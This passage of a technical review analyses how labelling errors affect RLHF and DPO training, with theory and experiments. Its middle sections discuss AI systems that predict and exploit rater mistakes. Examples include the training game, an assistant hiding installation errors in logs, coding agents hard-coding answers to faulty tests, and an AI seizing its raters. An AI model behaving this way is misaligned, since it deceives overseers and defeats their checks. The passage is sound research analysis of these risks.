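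The correction doesn't change which rule wins in this example because, as *Learning in the Presence of Corruption* (2015) points out, it only rescales and shifts this kind of loss when error rates are equal. It does more when the rates differ. Suppose raters wrongly approve 5% of bad outputs and wrongly reject 40% of good ones, and a model approves any output that raters are more likely than not to approve. By the formula of Natarajan and colleagues, the model will reject any output with less than an 82% chance of being good. It still ranks outputs correctly, but its cutoff is too high.

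In reinforcement learning, the correction replaces each label $r$ with $(r-\rho^+)/J$. *Noise-corrected GRPO* shows that this recovers, on average, the update that perfect labels would give, at least in a variant of GRPO that skips the division by the standard deviation. (Ordinary GRPO needs a further adjustment.) The algorithm already removes $\rho^+$ by subtracting the mean, so the correction only adds division by $J$. This restores the signal to its correct size relative to the penalty but magnifies the random scatter by the same factor, so a developer still needs more data to make up for the errors.

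Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, applied the correction to comparisons. If $L$ is the ordinary DPO loss for a recorded choice and $L'$ is the loss for the opposite choice, the corrected loss is

$$\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,L - \varepsilon\,L'}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

When the better reply already scores two points higher, a correct label has a weight of 0.12 and a wrong one 0.88. If 10% of the labels on such pairs are wrong, the average push towards the better reply is 0.9 × 0.12 − 0.1 × 0.88 = 0.02, compared with 0.12 for perfect labels, so the gap in scores almost stops growing. The corrected loss adds $\varepsilon/(1-2\varepsilon)$, which is 0.125 at this error rate, to both weights and brings the average push back to 0.12.

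Label smoothing, a common alternative, adds the $L'$ term instead of subtracting it. This makes the policy less confident, and in the same example it would narrow the gap instead of widening it. The corrected loss has the opposite weakness, because it pushes the policy harder in the wrong direction when a label is wrong. It relies on enough similar pairs having correct labels to outweigh the mistake.

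Ray Chowdhury and colleagues prove that training with the corrected loss needs roughly $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ times as much data as training on clean labels, the same factor as for the customs official. Their proof assumes that the error rate is known, that the policy is of a simplified kind in which only the last layer learns, and that the starting model's outputs cover the relevant features well. In practice they choose the error rate by trying different values.

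### Why the same error rate can be harmless or costly

Many developers don't correct their loss for labelling errors and stop training long before it converges. Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, analysed how often a model trained this way, with DPO or one of several related losses, picks the wrong reply to a new prompt. They assume that prompts fall into two clusters within the network's internal representation, and that the clusters call for opposite choices between two replies.

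The effect of labelling errors depends heavily on the clusters. If these are tight and far apart, the model's error stays close to zero until the share of wrong labels is just short of one half, and the gap between that threshold and one half shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt{N}$ with the number of labels $N$. If the clusters are loose or overlap, accuracy falls much earlier, and the data needed to maintain it grow at least as fast as $1/\big(\gamma^2(1-2\varepsilon)^2\big)$, where $\gamma$ measures how tight the clusters are. A 20% error rate may therefore have no visible effect on how well the model learns a preference it represents clearly, but noticeably impair its learning of a subtler one in the same dataset. Separation also depends on the model, so a stronger model may learn accurately from labels that are too noisy for a weaker one.

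The analysis covers training on a fixed dataset, not reinforcement learning, where the policy keeps producing new outputs for the reward model to score.

### When bad outputs are rare

The number of recorded approvals and rejections that are wrong depends on both the raters' error rates and how common bad outputs are. Suppose 1% of a million outputs are bad, and raters reject 5% of the good outputs and approve 5% of the bad ones.

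| | Approved | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 990,000 good outputs | 940,500 | 49,500 |
| 10,000 bad outputs | 500 | 9,500 |

Of the 59,000 rejections, 84% are wrong, compared with about 0.05% of the approvals. The share of wrong rejections is this high, even though the raters are right 95% of the time, because there are 99 good outputs for every bad one. For even half of the rejections to be correct, the raters would have to reject only about 1% of the good outputs.

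Training still favours good outputs despite the wrong rejections, since $J$ is 0.9 and a bad output is 19 times as likely to be rejected as a good one. But the wrong rejections cancel most of the encouragement that good outputs receive. The mean reward is 0.941, so each approval has an advantage of +0.059 and each rejection has one of −0.941. Over all the good outputs, approvals contribute about +55,500 and wrong rejections about −46,600, which leaves +8,900. The random pushes in training are much larger than this net effect, so learning from it takes a lot of data.

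The problem gets worse as training makes bad outputs rarer. When half of the outputs are bad, only 5% of rejections by these same raters are wrong, but this rises to 98% when only 0.1% of outputs are bad. If a developer collects rejected outputs at that stage as examples of bad behaviour, perhaps to train a filter, almost all of them will be good.

There are only 500 false positives, and how much harm they do depends on which outputs they are. If the errors are random, they are scattered across every kind of bad output, and raters still reject each kind 95% of the time, so the policy can't learn to produce just the outputs that were wrongly approved. If all 500 share a recognisable feature, the policy can learn to produce outputs with that feature.

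### What the results assume

Adding more labels averages out errors only if those errors are at least partly independent. Gupta and Joshi report a correlation of 0.53 between an automatic grader's failures on eight answers to the same question. By the standard formula for correlated samples, eight such labels average out errors about as well as 1.7 independent ones, although the difficulty of the question may explain some of the correlation. They also cite a finding that nine leading AI judges amount to about two independent votes. When human raters share mistakes, adding raters also averages out less error.

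The corrections also require the error rates. Angluin and Laird estimate $\varepsilon$ as the lowest rate at which any candidate rule disagrees with the labels, which is only valid if the correct rule is among the candidates. Agreement between raters gives another estimate, with the biases described in the previous section. The rates can also drift during training, as Rad and colleagues note, because the policy's outputs change. A developer who only wants the better policy to win doesn't need to know the rates, as long as $J$ is positive.

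The assumption that matters most is that errors don't depend on the item. Angluin and Laird give a small example in which this fails. Two items should both be labelled positive. Item *a* makes up 10% of the data and its labels are wrong 60% of the time, while item *b* makes up the other 90% and its labels are wrong 48% of the time. The average error rate is 49.2%, which is below one half. Yet the correct rule disagrees with 49.2% of the labels, while a rule that labels *a* negative and *b* positive disagrees with only 47.2%. More data would only make it more certain that the wrong rule fits the labels better.

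The example also works when the labels are much more accurate overall. If the error rate on *b* is 2% instead, only 7.8% of all labels are wrong, yet the wrong rule still fits better, disagreeing with 5.8% of the labels while the correct rule disagrees with 7.8%. Which rule fits better depends on the error rate on *a*. Im and Li remark that their guarantee should still hold when error rates vary between samples, with the average rate in place of $\varepsilon$, but that can only be true if the variation is unrelated to anything the model can detect in the samples.

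The tolerable error rate drops sharply if errors can fall wherever they do the most damage. Angluin and Laird cite a result by Kearns and Li that, for a wide range of problems, no algorithm can reliably reach an error below $d$ if an adversary controls a share $d$ or more of the examples. A learner that has to be right 99% of the time can thus tolerate nearly 50% random errors, given enough data, but less than 1% if an adversary chooses them. Human mistakes are rarely malicious, so most real cases should fall between these two limits.

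In principle, a corrected loss can handle errors that vary from item to item. *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (2016) gives a general formula that includes the one by Natarajan and colleagues as a special case. But *Understanding Instance-Level Label Noise* (2021) shows that this kind of correction relies on knowing the error rates for each item. A developer who knew where raters usually go wrong could fix those labels directly.

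An average $J$ can hide errors that are concentrated on particular tasks. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) examined training on programming tasks with test suites that accepted too many faulty programs but still had a $J$ well above zero. As the theory predicts, training did not amplify the errors. But in one run, close to half of the reward that leaked through the weak tests went to programs with real bugs, concentrated on tasks that could have been identified in advance.

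## The theory of systematic errors: why a few can decide between two policies

As in Angluin and Laird's example, a few concentrated mistakes can make a wrong rule fit the labels better than the correct one. Several AI safety researchers have argued that mistakes in human feedback can likewise favour the wrong policy. They compare the intended policy, which does what the developer wanted the labels to reward, with a rating-predicting policy, which does whatever it expects raters to approve. Even a very low rate of predictable errors gives the rating-predicting policy an advantage, and more data of the same quality increases that advantage.

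The arithmetic is correct given its assumptions, but people disagree about how well it describes real training. Much of the disagreement is about whether training ever compares the two policies.

### Two policies that differ only where raters are wrong

Suppose a developer trains on a million prompts, and on 1,000 of them raters predictably prefer a bad answer to a good one. On the other 999,000, good answers win the most approval, so both policies give the same answers and earn the same labels. On the remaining 1,000, the rating-predicting policy wins more approval because it gives the bad answer, while the intended policy still gives the good one.

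The 999,000 correct labels don't favour the intended policy, because the rating-predicting policy does equally well on them. The intended policy can't do better on average on any kind of prompt. It can at best tie overall, and only if raters make no predictable errors.

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) worked through a version of this comparison in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, written for the Alignment Research Center (ARC). In their thought experiment, an AI protects a diamond in a vault by choosing sequences of actions, many of them too complicated for people to follow. One component predicts what the vault's camera will show after each sequence, and people judge the predicted video. Some sequences would end with the diamond gone and the camera showing a fake. To predict that video, the predictor must in some sense have worked out that this would happen. ARC therefore wanted to add a "reporter",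 a component that answers questions using what the predictor has worked out. Developers would train it on cases simple enough for people to answer with confidence.

Training might produce either of two reporters. The direct translator translates the predictor's information about the vault into human terms. The human simulator predicts what a person would conclude from the video and gives that as its answer. They agree whenever the video is reliable, but if the diamond has been stolen and the camera shows a convincing fake, the direct translator reports the theft while the human simulator reports that the diamond is safe.

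The human simulator in one sense explains the labels better, because people produced them by watching videos. Christiano, Cotra and Xu point out that if those people ever make a mistake, training will favour the human simulator, which copies the mistake. They then mostly set human mistakes aside, because the problem remains even without them. On perfect labels the two reporters do equally well, and it isn't obvious which one training would produce.

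Cotra (2022), in *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover*, applied similar reasoning to an agent that earns rewards on a wide range of tasks. She imagines a company training a model capable enough to automate scientific research. She argues that this model would understand its own training and its raters' psychology at least as well as an English student understands how a professor's politics affect the marking. Its best strategy would be to always look good to raters and to deceive them whenever that earned more reward. She calls this "playing the training game".

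If the Catholic Church had trained such a model in the 1400s, for example, the model would have received more reward for denying that the Earth goes round the Sun than for saying so. Cotra also lists less dramatic errors that a model could exploit, such as raters' tendency to underestimate the hidden long-term harms of quick fixes and harms spread thinly over many people. She expects that a model trained by more thoughtful raters would exploit those raters' errors instead.

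### Counting the advantage in bits

Information theory can measure how strongly the labels favour one policy. We can treat each policy as a hypothesis about which labels raters will give. If a hypothesis gave probability $p$ to a label that then occurred, it receives a penalty of $\log_2(1/p)$ bits, which is near zero when $p$ is close to 1 and grows as $p$ shrinks. In a Bayesian comparison, each extra bit of penalty halves a hypothesis's odds.

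Taken literally, the intended policy predicts that every label will be correct, and a single wrong one would rule it out. A fairer comparison lets it allow for random mistakes at the true error rate $\varepsilon$. A correct label then has probability $1-\varepsilon$ and a wrong one has probability $\varepsilon$, so over $N$ labels the total cost is

$$N\,H(\varepsilon), \qquad H(\varepsilon) = \varepsilon\log_2\frac{1}{\varepsilon} + (1-\varepsilon)\log_2\frac{1}{1-\varepsilon}$$

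where $H$ is the binary entropy. With a million labels and an error rate of 0.1%, each of the 1,000 wrong labels costs about 10 bits. Each correct label costs only 0.0014 bits, the price of having allowed for a mistake, but there are 999,000 of them and they add another 1,400 bits or so. A perfect predictor of ratings pays nothing.

| Error rate | Wrong labels in a million | Cost to the intended policy |
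|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 11,400 bits |
| 0.05% | 500 | 6,200 bits |
| 0.01% | 100 | 1,500 bits |

The rating-predicting policy may start at a disadvantage, because a Bayesian comparison usually gives simpler hypotheses better starting odds. If it takes $K$ more bits to describe than the intended policy, its starting odds are $2^K$ times worse, and it overtakes the intended policy when $N\,H(\varepsilon)$ exceeds $K$. Collecting more labels raises $N$ without changing $K$. At an error rate of 0.1%, 33,000 labels (one for each prompt used to train InstructGPT's reward model) would overcome a disadvantage of about 380 bits, and a million labels would overcome one of about 11,400 bits.

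The calculation assumes that the errors follow a pattern. A policy could match 1,000 arbitrary mistakes by memorising where they are, but there are roughly $2^{11{,}400}$ ways to choose 1,000 items from a million, so the list would take about as many bits as it saved. A short rule for when raters go wrong would take few bits and so keep nearly the whole saving. The AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky relied on errors having a pattern in item 20 of a list of reasons to expect advanced AI to be lethal. *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings* (Wentworth and Tyre, 2023), a written dialogue about that item, quotes him as calling raters' errors "regular, compactly describable, predictable". The best explanation of people's ratings therefore also predicts their mistakes.

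Random errors cost both policies the same, since neither can predict them, but they also make systematic errors harder to detect. Suppose raters make systematic errors on a share $s$ of items, and a further share $q$ of all labels then flips at random. The rating-predicting policy disagrees with the labels at rate $q$ and the intended policy at rate $q + s(1-2q)$, so the difference in cost is

$$N\left[H\big(q + s(1-2q)\big) - H(q)\right]$$

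For a million labels and $s = 0.1\%$, the advantage falls from 11,400 bits with no random errors to about 2,500 bits when 10% of labels flip and 790 bits when 25% do. The 25% rate is close to the error rate that the agreement formula gave for Anthropic's early crowdworkers, so ordinary noise in human feedback could shrink the advantage more than tenfold without reversing it.

Using a wide variety of raters might make some systematic errors more like random ones. In the *Appendices* to her essay, Cotra grants that a model might manipulate less if it is unsure who is rating it. She doubts that the errors would cancel completely, because flattery works on most people and a prompt often contains clues about what kind of person will judge the answer.

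### From predicting labels to earning reward

The count in bits applies most directly to a reward model, which is trained to predict labels. A policy is rewarded for its outputs, and an error can be predictable even when exploiting it would not increase the reward. Suppose all the wrong labels fall in a recognisable 2% of items, where raters are wrong 5% of the time. A predictor that used this pattern would save about 5,700 of the 11,400 bits. But the correct label is still the best guess for every item, so a policy that acted on its best guesses would behave exactly like the intended one.

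How much a policy gains from rating errors also depends on what it can do. For example, raters might approve 95% of correct answers, 60% of confident bluffs and 20% of honest admissions of ignorance. A policy gains nothing by bluffing on questions it can answer correctly. If it can answer 99% of questions correctly, bluffing on the rest instead of admitting ignorance raises its overall approval rate by 0.4 percentage points, but if it can answer only 70%, the gain is 12 points. Developers who train on harder tasks can therefore strengthen the incentive to bluff even if their raters get no worse.

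A simple model from evolutionary theory, the replicator equation, shows how a small advantage in reward can build up. Each update multiplies a policy's share by its reward relative to the average. If raters approve the rating-predicting policy every time and the intended policy 99.9% of the time, each update multiplies the odds between them by about 1.001. After 10,000 updates the odds have grown by a factor of

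$$1.001^{10{,}000} \approx 22{,}000$$

A rating-predicting policy that began with a share of one in a million would have a share of about 2% after 10,000 updates and 99.8% after 20,000. With an advantage of 0.01%, the first 10,000 updates would multiply its odds by only 2.7.

A factor of 22,000 corresponds to about 14 bits, far less than the 11,400 bits from fitting a million labels with the same error rate. A hypothesis that gave a label a probability of one in a thousand loses a factor of a thousand when that label occurs, whereas a policy that misses a reward loses only that reward. The two-policy argument is therefore much stronger for reward models than for the policies that developers train against them. (A biased reward model passes its errors on to the policy, of course.)

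The replicator model also leaves out the penalty for drifting from the starting model, which limits how far training can raise the odds of a bad answer that raters prefer. This limit depends on $\beta$, as described earlier, but not on how rare the affected prompts are, because the two policies behave alike on all other prompts and so receive the same rewards and penalties there. Rarer errors take longer to learn, but given enough training the policy exploits them just as fully.

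*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (Mallen and Shlegeris, 2025) extends this reasoning beyond two policies. It treats a model as a collection of "cognitive patterns", computations that influence the model's actions. Reinforcement learning strengthens the patterns that lead to rewarded actions. The paper's example is a coding agent whose reward combines the number of tests passed, some of which are wrong, with a reward model's score. An agent that aims only to pass the correct tests earns less than one that also passes the wrong tests and raises the reward model's score, so training doesn't most favour the motivation the developer intended.

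Several other motivations would also earn the highest reward. One agent might pursue reward itself, and another might pursue some long-term goal and behave well in training to achieve it. An agent could also have a patchwork of narrow habits, such as hard-coding the expected answer whenever a test looks wrong. The two-policy comparison leaves out this patchwork, which resembles the intended policy with a few exceptions added. Each exception needs only a short rule, so the patchwork could be easier to learn than a general ability to predict raters.

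Mallen and Shlegeris expect patchworks to do worse in new situations, where a policy that works out what will earn reward can adapt immediately. They also think a patchwork might be enough if developers use only a handful of reward functions.

### Raters who see only part of what happened

Many predictable errors arise because raters can't see everything, as when people watched a simulated hand move in front of the camera. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) distinguish the true value of a course of events from its apparent value, which is what a person would estimate from the part they observe. They prove that, with unlimited comparisons, RLHF learns the apparent value, so it selects the policy with the highest average apparent value even if another policy has a higher average true value.

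Suppose the best policy has a true value of 10 and an apparent value of 9, while the policy that training favours has a true value of 8 and an apparent value of 11. Apparent value minus true value is −1 for the best policy and +3 for the favoured one. This difference equals the average amount by which people overestimate a policy minus the average amount by which they underestimate it, so people must overestimate the favoured policy more than the best one, underestimate it less, or both. The same reasoning works for any numbers in which the favoured policy looks better but is worse, provided that the same events always look the same to the rater.

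Lang and colleagues use "deceptive inflation" for a rise in overestimation that makes a policy look better, and "overjustification" for a fall in underestimation that the policy gives up true value to achieve. In their examples, an AI assistant installs software while the user reads a log. In one, a working graphics driver is worth +1 and a failed installation is worth −5, so a log that shows both looks worth −4. If the assistant hides the error message, the log shows only the driver and may look worth +1.

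Training rewards hiding errors unless the user is suspicious enough of silent logs. If the user is too suspicious, the assistant instead learns to produce long logs that the user doesn't want, to prove that it did the work. When Lang and colleagues trained simple agents on simulated feedback, these changes in behaviour occurred almost exactly where the theory predicted.

A developer who knew exactly what raters believe, based on what they see, could sometimes recover the true values. In four simulated cases, taking those beliefs into account led to the best policy three times, while ordinary RLHF never did. Lang and colleagues attribute one of the three successes to luck, because the feedback in that case was compatible with more than one set of values. They prove that when only one set fits, small errors in the developer's model of raters' beliefs lead to only small errors in the inferred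 values. Real raters would be harder to model, since nobody forms beliefs about every detail of a complicated computer system.

The theorem holds even if the policy has no model of its raters. A policy could learn to hide error messages simply because outputs that hid them scored better.

### Is the rating-predicting policy harder to learn?

A perfect rating predictor has to know both what raters are trying to reward and how they go wrong, so it could easily be the more complex policy. At an error rate of 0.1%, a million labels provide 11,400 bits, or about 1,400 bytes. That is less than a page of plain text, and far too little to describe a human mind from scratch.

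A few hundred bits is plenty, however, to specify a rule such as "raters trust confident answers and rarely check links", as long as the model already has the concepts. Language models get many of these concepts from pretraining, in which they learn to predict large amounts of human writing. In the dialogue with Tyre, Wentworth expects a capable AI to have learned both a roughly human concept of happiness and a model of the process that produces ratings. The extra complexity $K$ is then only the difference in complexity between directing the AI's behaviour at one concept and directing it at the other. This difference could be small and could favour either policy, in which case even a few hundred bits from the labels might decide which policy training selects.

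*Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) offers some evidence that a model can learn to make an error while still representing the correct answer. The researchers fine-tuned language models to make systematic mistakes only when the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. Simple classifiers applied to the models' middle layers could usually still recover the correct answers in those cases. This shows that such a policy is possible, but it is weak evidence about how easily one would arise by accident, because real raters' habits are rarely tied to a single word.

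In ARC's thought experiment, the intended policy, a direct translator, could be more complex than a human simulator. The translator has to match the predictor's internal description of the world, which might track what is at every point in space, with human ideas such as "the diamond is in the vault". The simulator only has to reproduce how a person reasons about a video. *ELK prize results*, ARC's assessment of proposed solutions, considers the case in which simulating a human is much simpler and faster than translating. Even a simulator deliberately scrambled to do badly at other tasks that involve predicting people could then be simpler than the translator. A training method that penalised complexity or an aptitude for such tasks would still favour the scrambled simulator.

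Nobody can currently calculate $K$ for a large neural network. Machine learning has inductive biases, or built-in preferences among solutions that fit the data equally well, and *How likely is deceptive alignment?* describes them as confusing and poorly understood. The bit count therefore shows how much complexity the labels could outweigh, but not which policy training would select.

### Would training find it?

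Gradient descent adjusts a single network in small steps rather than weighing every possible policy at once, as a Bayesian comparison does. Mallen and Shlegeris use the Bayesian picture only as a rough analogy. They suggest treating a model's motivations as a draw from the updated odds, so the highest-scoring candidate is not guaranteed to be drawn. They also note that pretraining still shapes much of what language models do after reinforcement learning.

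A policy can't learn from a behaviour it never tries. If a trick has a one in ten million chance of appearing in any one answer, there is a 90% chance that it won't appear at all in a million answers, however much reward it would have earned. The replicator model leaves out this problem because it gives every policy a share from the start, no matter how small. Mallen and Shlegeris think that many models finish training without discovering some ways of cheating that would have earned them more reward.

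Some exploits can develop gradually. A policy's answers already vary in how confident they sound, so training can increase confidence a little at a time. Near the start of the dialogue, Tyre describes a similar process in which raters catch some accidental misrepresentations and reward the rest, and repeated selection makes the surviving ones more sophisticated. The objection that a policy may never sample an exploit is therefore stronger for exploits that need several unusual steps, such as tampering with a log, than for flattery or bluffing. Experiments with graders that have known loopholes can measure how readily a policy finds each kind.

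Habits formed early could also persist. A model that gets caught cheating a few times at the start of training may stop trying, and so never discover a subtler way of cheating that would have worked. Tyre suggests that "don't hurt people" is a simpler lesson than a detailed model of the rating process, and that an AI would learn it before it was capable of modelling that process. Wheaton similarly argues in *Deceptive Alignment is <1% Likely by Default* that if an AI understands what its developers want before it becomes strongly goal-directed, it is very unlikely to behave well in training in order to pursue other goals later.

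Tyre recognises that early habits will protect people only if the AI generalises from them, but not too far. An AI penalised separately for stabbing, shooting and freezing people could learn to respect their bodily autonomy, which would also protect them from dangers that never came up in training. But if it generalises further, to the process that produced all those penalties, it ends up with the rating-predicting policy. Wentworth expects more general intelligence to rely less on separate habits and more on explicit models of the world, including a model of what produces reward. Tyre was less sure, because GPT-4 seemed fairly general but closer to a collection of overlapping rules of thumb.

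Cotra thinks it is dangerous to assume that training will be powerful enough to produce a model that transforms science, yet weak enough to leave the model honest when dishonesty predictably gets more reward. In the *Appendices*, she says she would change her mind if researchers repeatedly predicted, in different domains, the particular way in which training falls short of the best strategy. For example, they might reward a model for approaching red objects and correctly predict that it would approach purple ones instead.

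Her reply is strongest when cheating earns noticeably more reward and the model can work out how to cheat. It is less convincing when the error rate is 0.1% or below. In the replicator model, such a small advantage takes thousands of updates to matter, and a developer might stop training before then. Stopping early would be enough to explain why the intended policy survived, without any general flaw in gradient descent.

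### Small losses, motives and catastrophe

Tyre first asked why a reward model that is slightly wrong in a predictable direction should be disastrous, when it might lose only a little value in a few places. The loss is indeed small if the reward for every output is within a small $\delta$ of its true value. The output with the highest reward can then be at most $2\delta$ worse than the best one, since the reward can overrate it by at most $\delta$ and underrate the best by at most $\delta$. Wentworth accepts that an approximate reward is fine if it is approximately right everywhere.

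A low average error gives no such guarantee. If the reward is perfect for 99.9% of outputs and wrong by one point for the rest, the average error is only 0.001, but a policy that searches for high rewards may end up producing mainly outputs from that 0.1%. Tyre gives an everyday example of the same problem. After deciding at 20 to maximise the number of pages read per day, Tyre drifted towards lighter books that were faster to read.

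Strongly optimising a flawed reward doesn't always destroy value. One commenter on the dialogue models reward as true value plus an error and reports theorems about selecting outputs with ever higher rewards. When extreme true values are more common than extreme errors, the selected outputs keep getting better. The same can hold when value and error are independent and extremes of both are rare. Another commenter objects that independence is unrealistic. This seems right for exploitable errors, because a policy can learn to produce the outputs that raters overrate.

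Yudkowsky goes further and claims that perfectly maximising the rewards people assign would kill them. Wentworth stresses that this claim is conditional. It leaves open whether training on ratings would produce an AI that tries to maximise them. Wentworth does expect a sufficiently capable AI trained this way to try to maximise its ratings, and imagines one that locks its raters into mechanical suits that press the approval button for them.

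Tyre replies that training would penalise anything like that. Wentworth answers that an AI with an accurate model of its training would behave well in a simulation because real people were rating it, and that the same reasoning would lead it to seize the real raters once it could. The AI in this story already understands its situation and cares about ratings in general. A small rate of wrong labels could favour such an AI over an honest one, but wouldn't by itself give it that understanding or motivation.

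Cotra similarly concedes that playing the training game wouldn't necessarily threaten humanity's existence if it never went beyond shading the truth, as students, advertisers and politicians do for their audiences all the time. Her prediction of a takeover also assumes that companies race to build the most powerful models they can, that training on human feedback can produce models able to overpower humanity, and that developers take only the most obvious precautions. She adopts the assumptions about racing and precautions to make the argument clear, without claiming that they are true.

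Developers also can't tell why a model exploits a labelling error just by seeing that it does. For example, a coding agent might lose reward because it refuses to hard-code the answer to a faulty test. Training might turn it into an agent that pursues reward, but Mallen and Shlegeris point out that training might instead leave its motives unchanged and give it the false belief that its developers want hard-coded answers. The two agents would behave identically in training. If the developers then convinced them that hard-coding was unwelcome, the agent with the false belief should stop, while the agent that pursues reward would continue wherever hard-coding still earned reward.

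## Experiments that train on labels with known errors

Researchers can test the theory by corrupting a known share of the labels they treat as correct and training a model on the result. If nothing else changes, any loss of performance must come from the added errors. These experiments mostly confirm that training tolerates random errors well. They reveal less about exploitable errors, because the easiest way to corrupt labels is to flip them at random, and a model can't learn to cause a random flip.

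### Image classifiers that learned from mostly wrong labels

The best-known early result concerns images. In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) added 100 randomly labelled examples to MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, for every correctly labelled one. About 89% of the labels were then wrong, but a small neural network trained on them classified 91% of new digits correctly. With 10 random labels for each correct one, a larger network reached 85% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories.

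This was possible because the wrong labels were spread over nine digits. In the MNIST experiment, a picture of a 7 had the label 7 about 11 times in 101 and each of the other labels about 10 times, so over many images the correct label was still slightly more common than any other. Rolnick and colleagues also concentrated the wrong labels on particular digits, and accuracy stayed high until the most common wrong digit was about as frequent as the right one.

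Priebe, Huang and colleagues later proved, in *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise* (2022), that with enough data certain networks approach the best possible accuracy if the errors are spread evenly and the share of wrong labels is below $(K-1)/K$, where $K$ is the number of categories. For ten digits the limit is 90%, just above the 89% in the MNIST experiment. For a choice between two replies it is only 50%, because all the errors fall on the one wrong answer. The MNIST result therefore doesn't mean a reward model could learn from preferences that are 89% wrong.

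The errors also greatly increased the number of labels needed for training. To reach 90% accuracy on MNIST, Rolnick and colleagues needed 2,000 correct labels when each came with 10 random ones, and 10,000 when each came with 50. The training set grew from 22,000 labels to 510,000, a factor of 23. The inverse-square rule from Angluin and Laird's analysis predicts a factor of about 21, since the correct label's lead over each wrong one shrank from 1 in 11 to 1 in 51.

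In all these experiments, the chance of a wrong label could depend on an image's category but not on the individual image. A 7 with a bar through it was no more likely to get a wrong label than any other 7. If people had consistently labelled barred 7s as 4s, the network would presumably have learned to do the same.

### Flipped preferences

Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, ran a similar experiment with preferences. They used DPO to train a 770-million-parameter language model on two tasks, summarising Reddit posts and replying as a helpful assistant. A larger model replaced the rater. Its scores determined which of two replies was the correct choice, and were also used to measure the win rate, which is how often the trained model's replies beat those of the starting model.

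When fewer than 30% of the labels were wrong, another ten percentage points of errors lowered the win rate by less than ten points. Above 40%, another ten points lowered it by 20 to 30, and the abstract's warning that ten points of errors can lower the win rate by 30 points applies only to this range. The steep drop is unsurprising given the Youden index $J$, which falls from 0.6 to 0.4 when wrong labels increase from 20% to 30%, but from 0.2 to zero when they increase from 40% to 50%. With 45% of the labels wrong, the trained model still beat the starting model more than half the time.

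The agreement formula gave error rates of roughly 16% to 24% for the early human datasets. If those errors were random, these rates would fall on the less steep part of this curve.

Gao and colleagues compared three kinds of error: purely random flips, flips that were more likely when two replies had similar scores, and choices made after adding random amounts to the scores. At the same error rate, all three did about the same harm, and they concluded that the rate matters more than the type. But none of the three consistently favoured a feature such as length or a confident tone, so the model had no pattern to exploit. One larger model both supplied the correct labels and scored the results, so any bias of its own would have counted as quality.

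A heavier penalty for drifting from the starting model didn't help, and sometimes made things worse. This fits the earlier result that the outcome depends on $J/\beta$, which a larger $\beta$ reduces further. Discarding pairs with similar scores helped when the errors were concentrated in those pairs, but made no difference when the errors were random flips. This method also relied on the scores that defined the correct answers, and a real developer wouldn't have those scores.

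### Training methods that expect wrong labels

The corrected losses described earlier, including the version of DPO by Ray Chowdhury and colleagues, need an estimate of the error rate. Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, propose a method called R3M that doesn't. It gives each label its own adjustment $\delta \ge 0$, which it adds to the difference between the two scores in the Bradley–Terry formula:

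$$P(\text{recorded choice}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}} + \delta)}}$$

Using the adjustment adds a penalty of $\lambda\delta$ to the training loss. $\delta$ stays at zero if a label fits the current scores well, but if the label contradicts them, $\delta$ rises until the label's weight has fallen to $\lambda$. In the earlier example with a two-point gap, setting $\lambda = 0.2$ lowers the wrong label's weight from 0.88 to 0.2 and leaves the correct label's at 0.12.

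Bukharin and colleagues prove that R3M can learn the true rewards if the number of wrong labels grows more slowly than the dataset. Their guarantee therefore doesn't cover raters who make mistakes at a constant rate.

Pan and colleagues, who ran the Cleanlab audit described earlier, developed SelectiveRM, which compares each label with the reward model's scores for similar answers and leaves out the labels that fit worst. It is meant to leave out about as many labels as are wrong. They tested it by flipping 20% of the labels in three datasets. The table shows win rates for R3M, where higher is better, and mean squared errors for SelectiveRM, where lower is better.

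| Method | Model and data | Labels flipped | Ordinary training | With the method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R3M | Llama-2 7B, dialogue | none | 59.9% | 64.1% |
| R3M | Llama-2 7B, summaries | none | 57.7% | 62.1% |
| SelectiveRM | Reward model, HelpSteer | 20% | 0.083 | 0.063 |
| SelectiveRM | Reward model, UltraFeedback | 20% | 0.120 | 0.107 |
| SelectiveRM | Reward model, PKU-SafeRLHF | 20% | 0.089 | 0.057 |

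R3M made its gains of about four points with the original human labels, which Bukharin and colleagues take as a sign that those labels contain errors. With 800 test prompts per task, part of the difference could be due to chance. R3M kept its lead over DPO when they flipped a further 10% or 20% of the labels at random. In the dialogue data, HH-RLHF, it treated 1.2% of the labels as outliers, while Cleanlab flagged 39%. The 1.2% is not an independent estimate of the error rate, because it depends partly on the setting of $\lambda$.

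Pan and colleagues also tried 15 existing methods for handling wrong labels, and all of them had a lower mean squared error than ordinary training. The best had errors of 0.066 on HelpSteer and 0.108 on UltraFeedback, close to those of SelectiveRM. A method that corrects the loss using estimated error rates reduced the error on HelpSteer only from 0.083 to 0.080. Pan and colleagues then used the reward models to train a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 for 20 steps. The model scored 2 to 5 percentage points higher on three safety tests when trained with SelectiveRM than with an ordinary reward model.

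Like Cleanlab, both methods look for labels that conflict with what the model has learned from the other labels, so a bias that most raters share can again make the correct labels look wrong. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that SelectiveRM may fail if the errors follow patterns similar to those of correct labels.

Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) seem at first sight to have overcome this problem in *Beyond Binary Preferences*. They trained a reward model based on Llama-3.1-8B on preferences graded from −3 to +3, using a loss with learned boundaries between grades. They then shifted labels by one grade, which they called systematic noise. Average accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, was 84.3% with the original labels and 84.6% with every label shifted.

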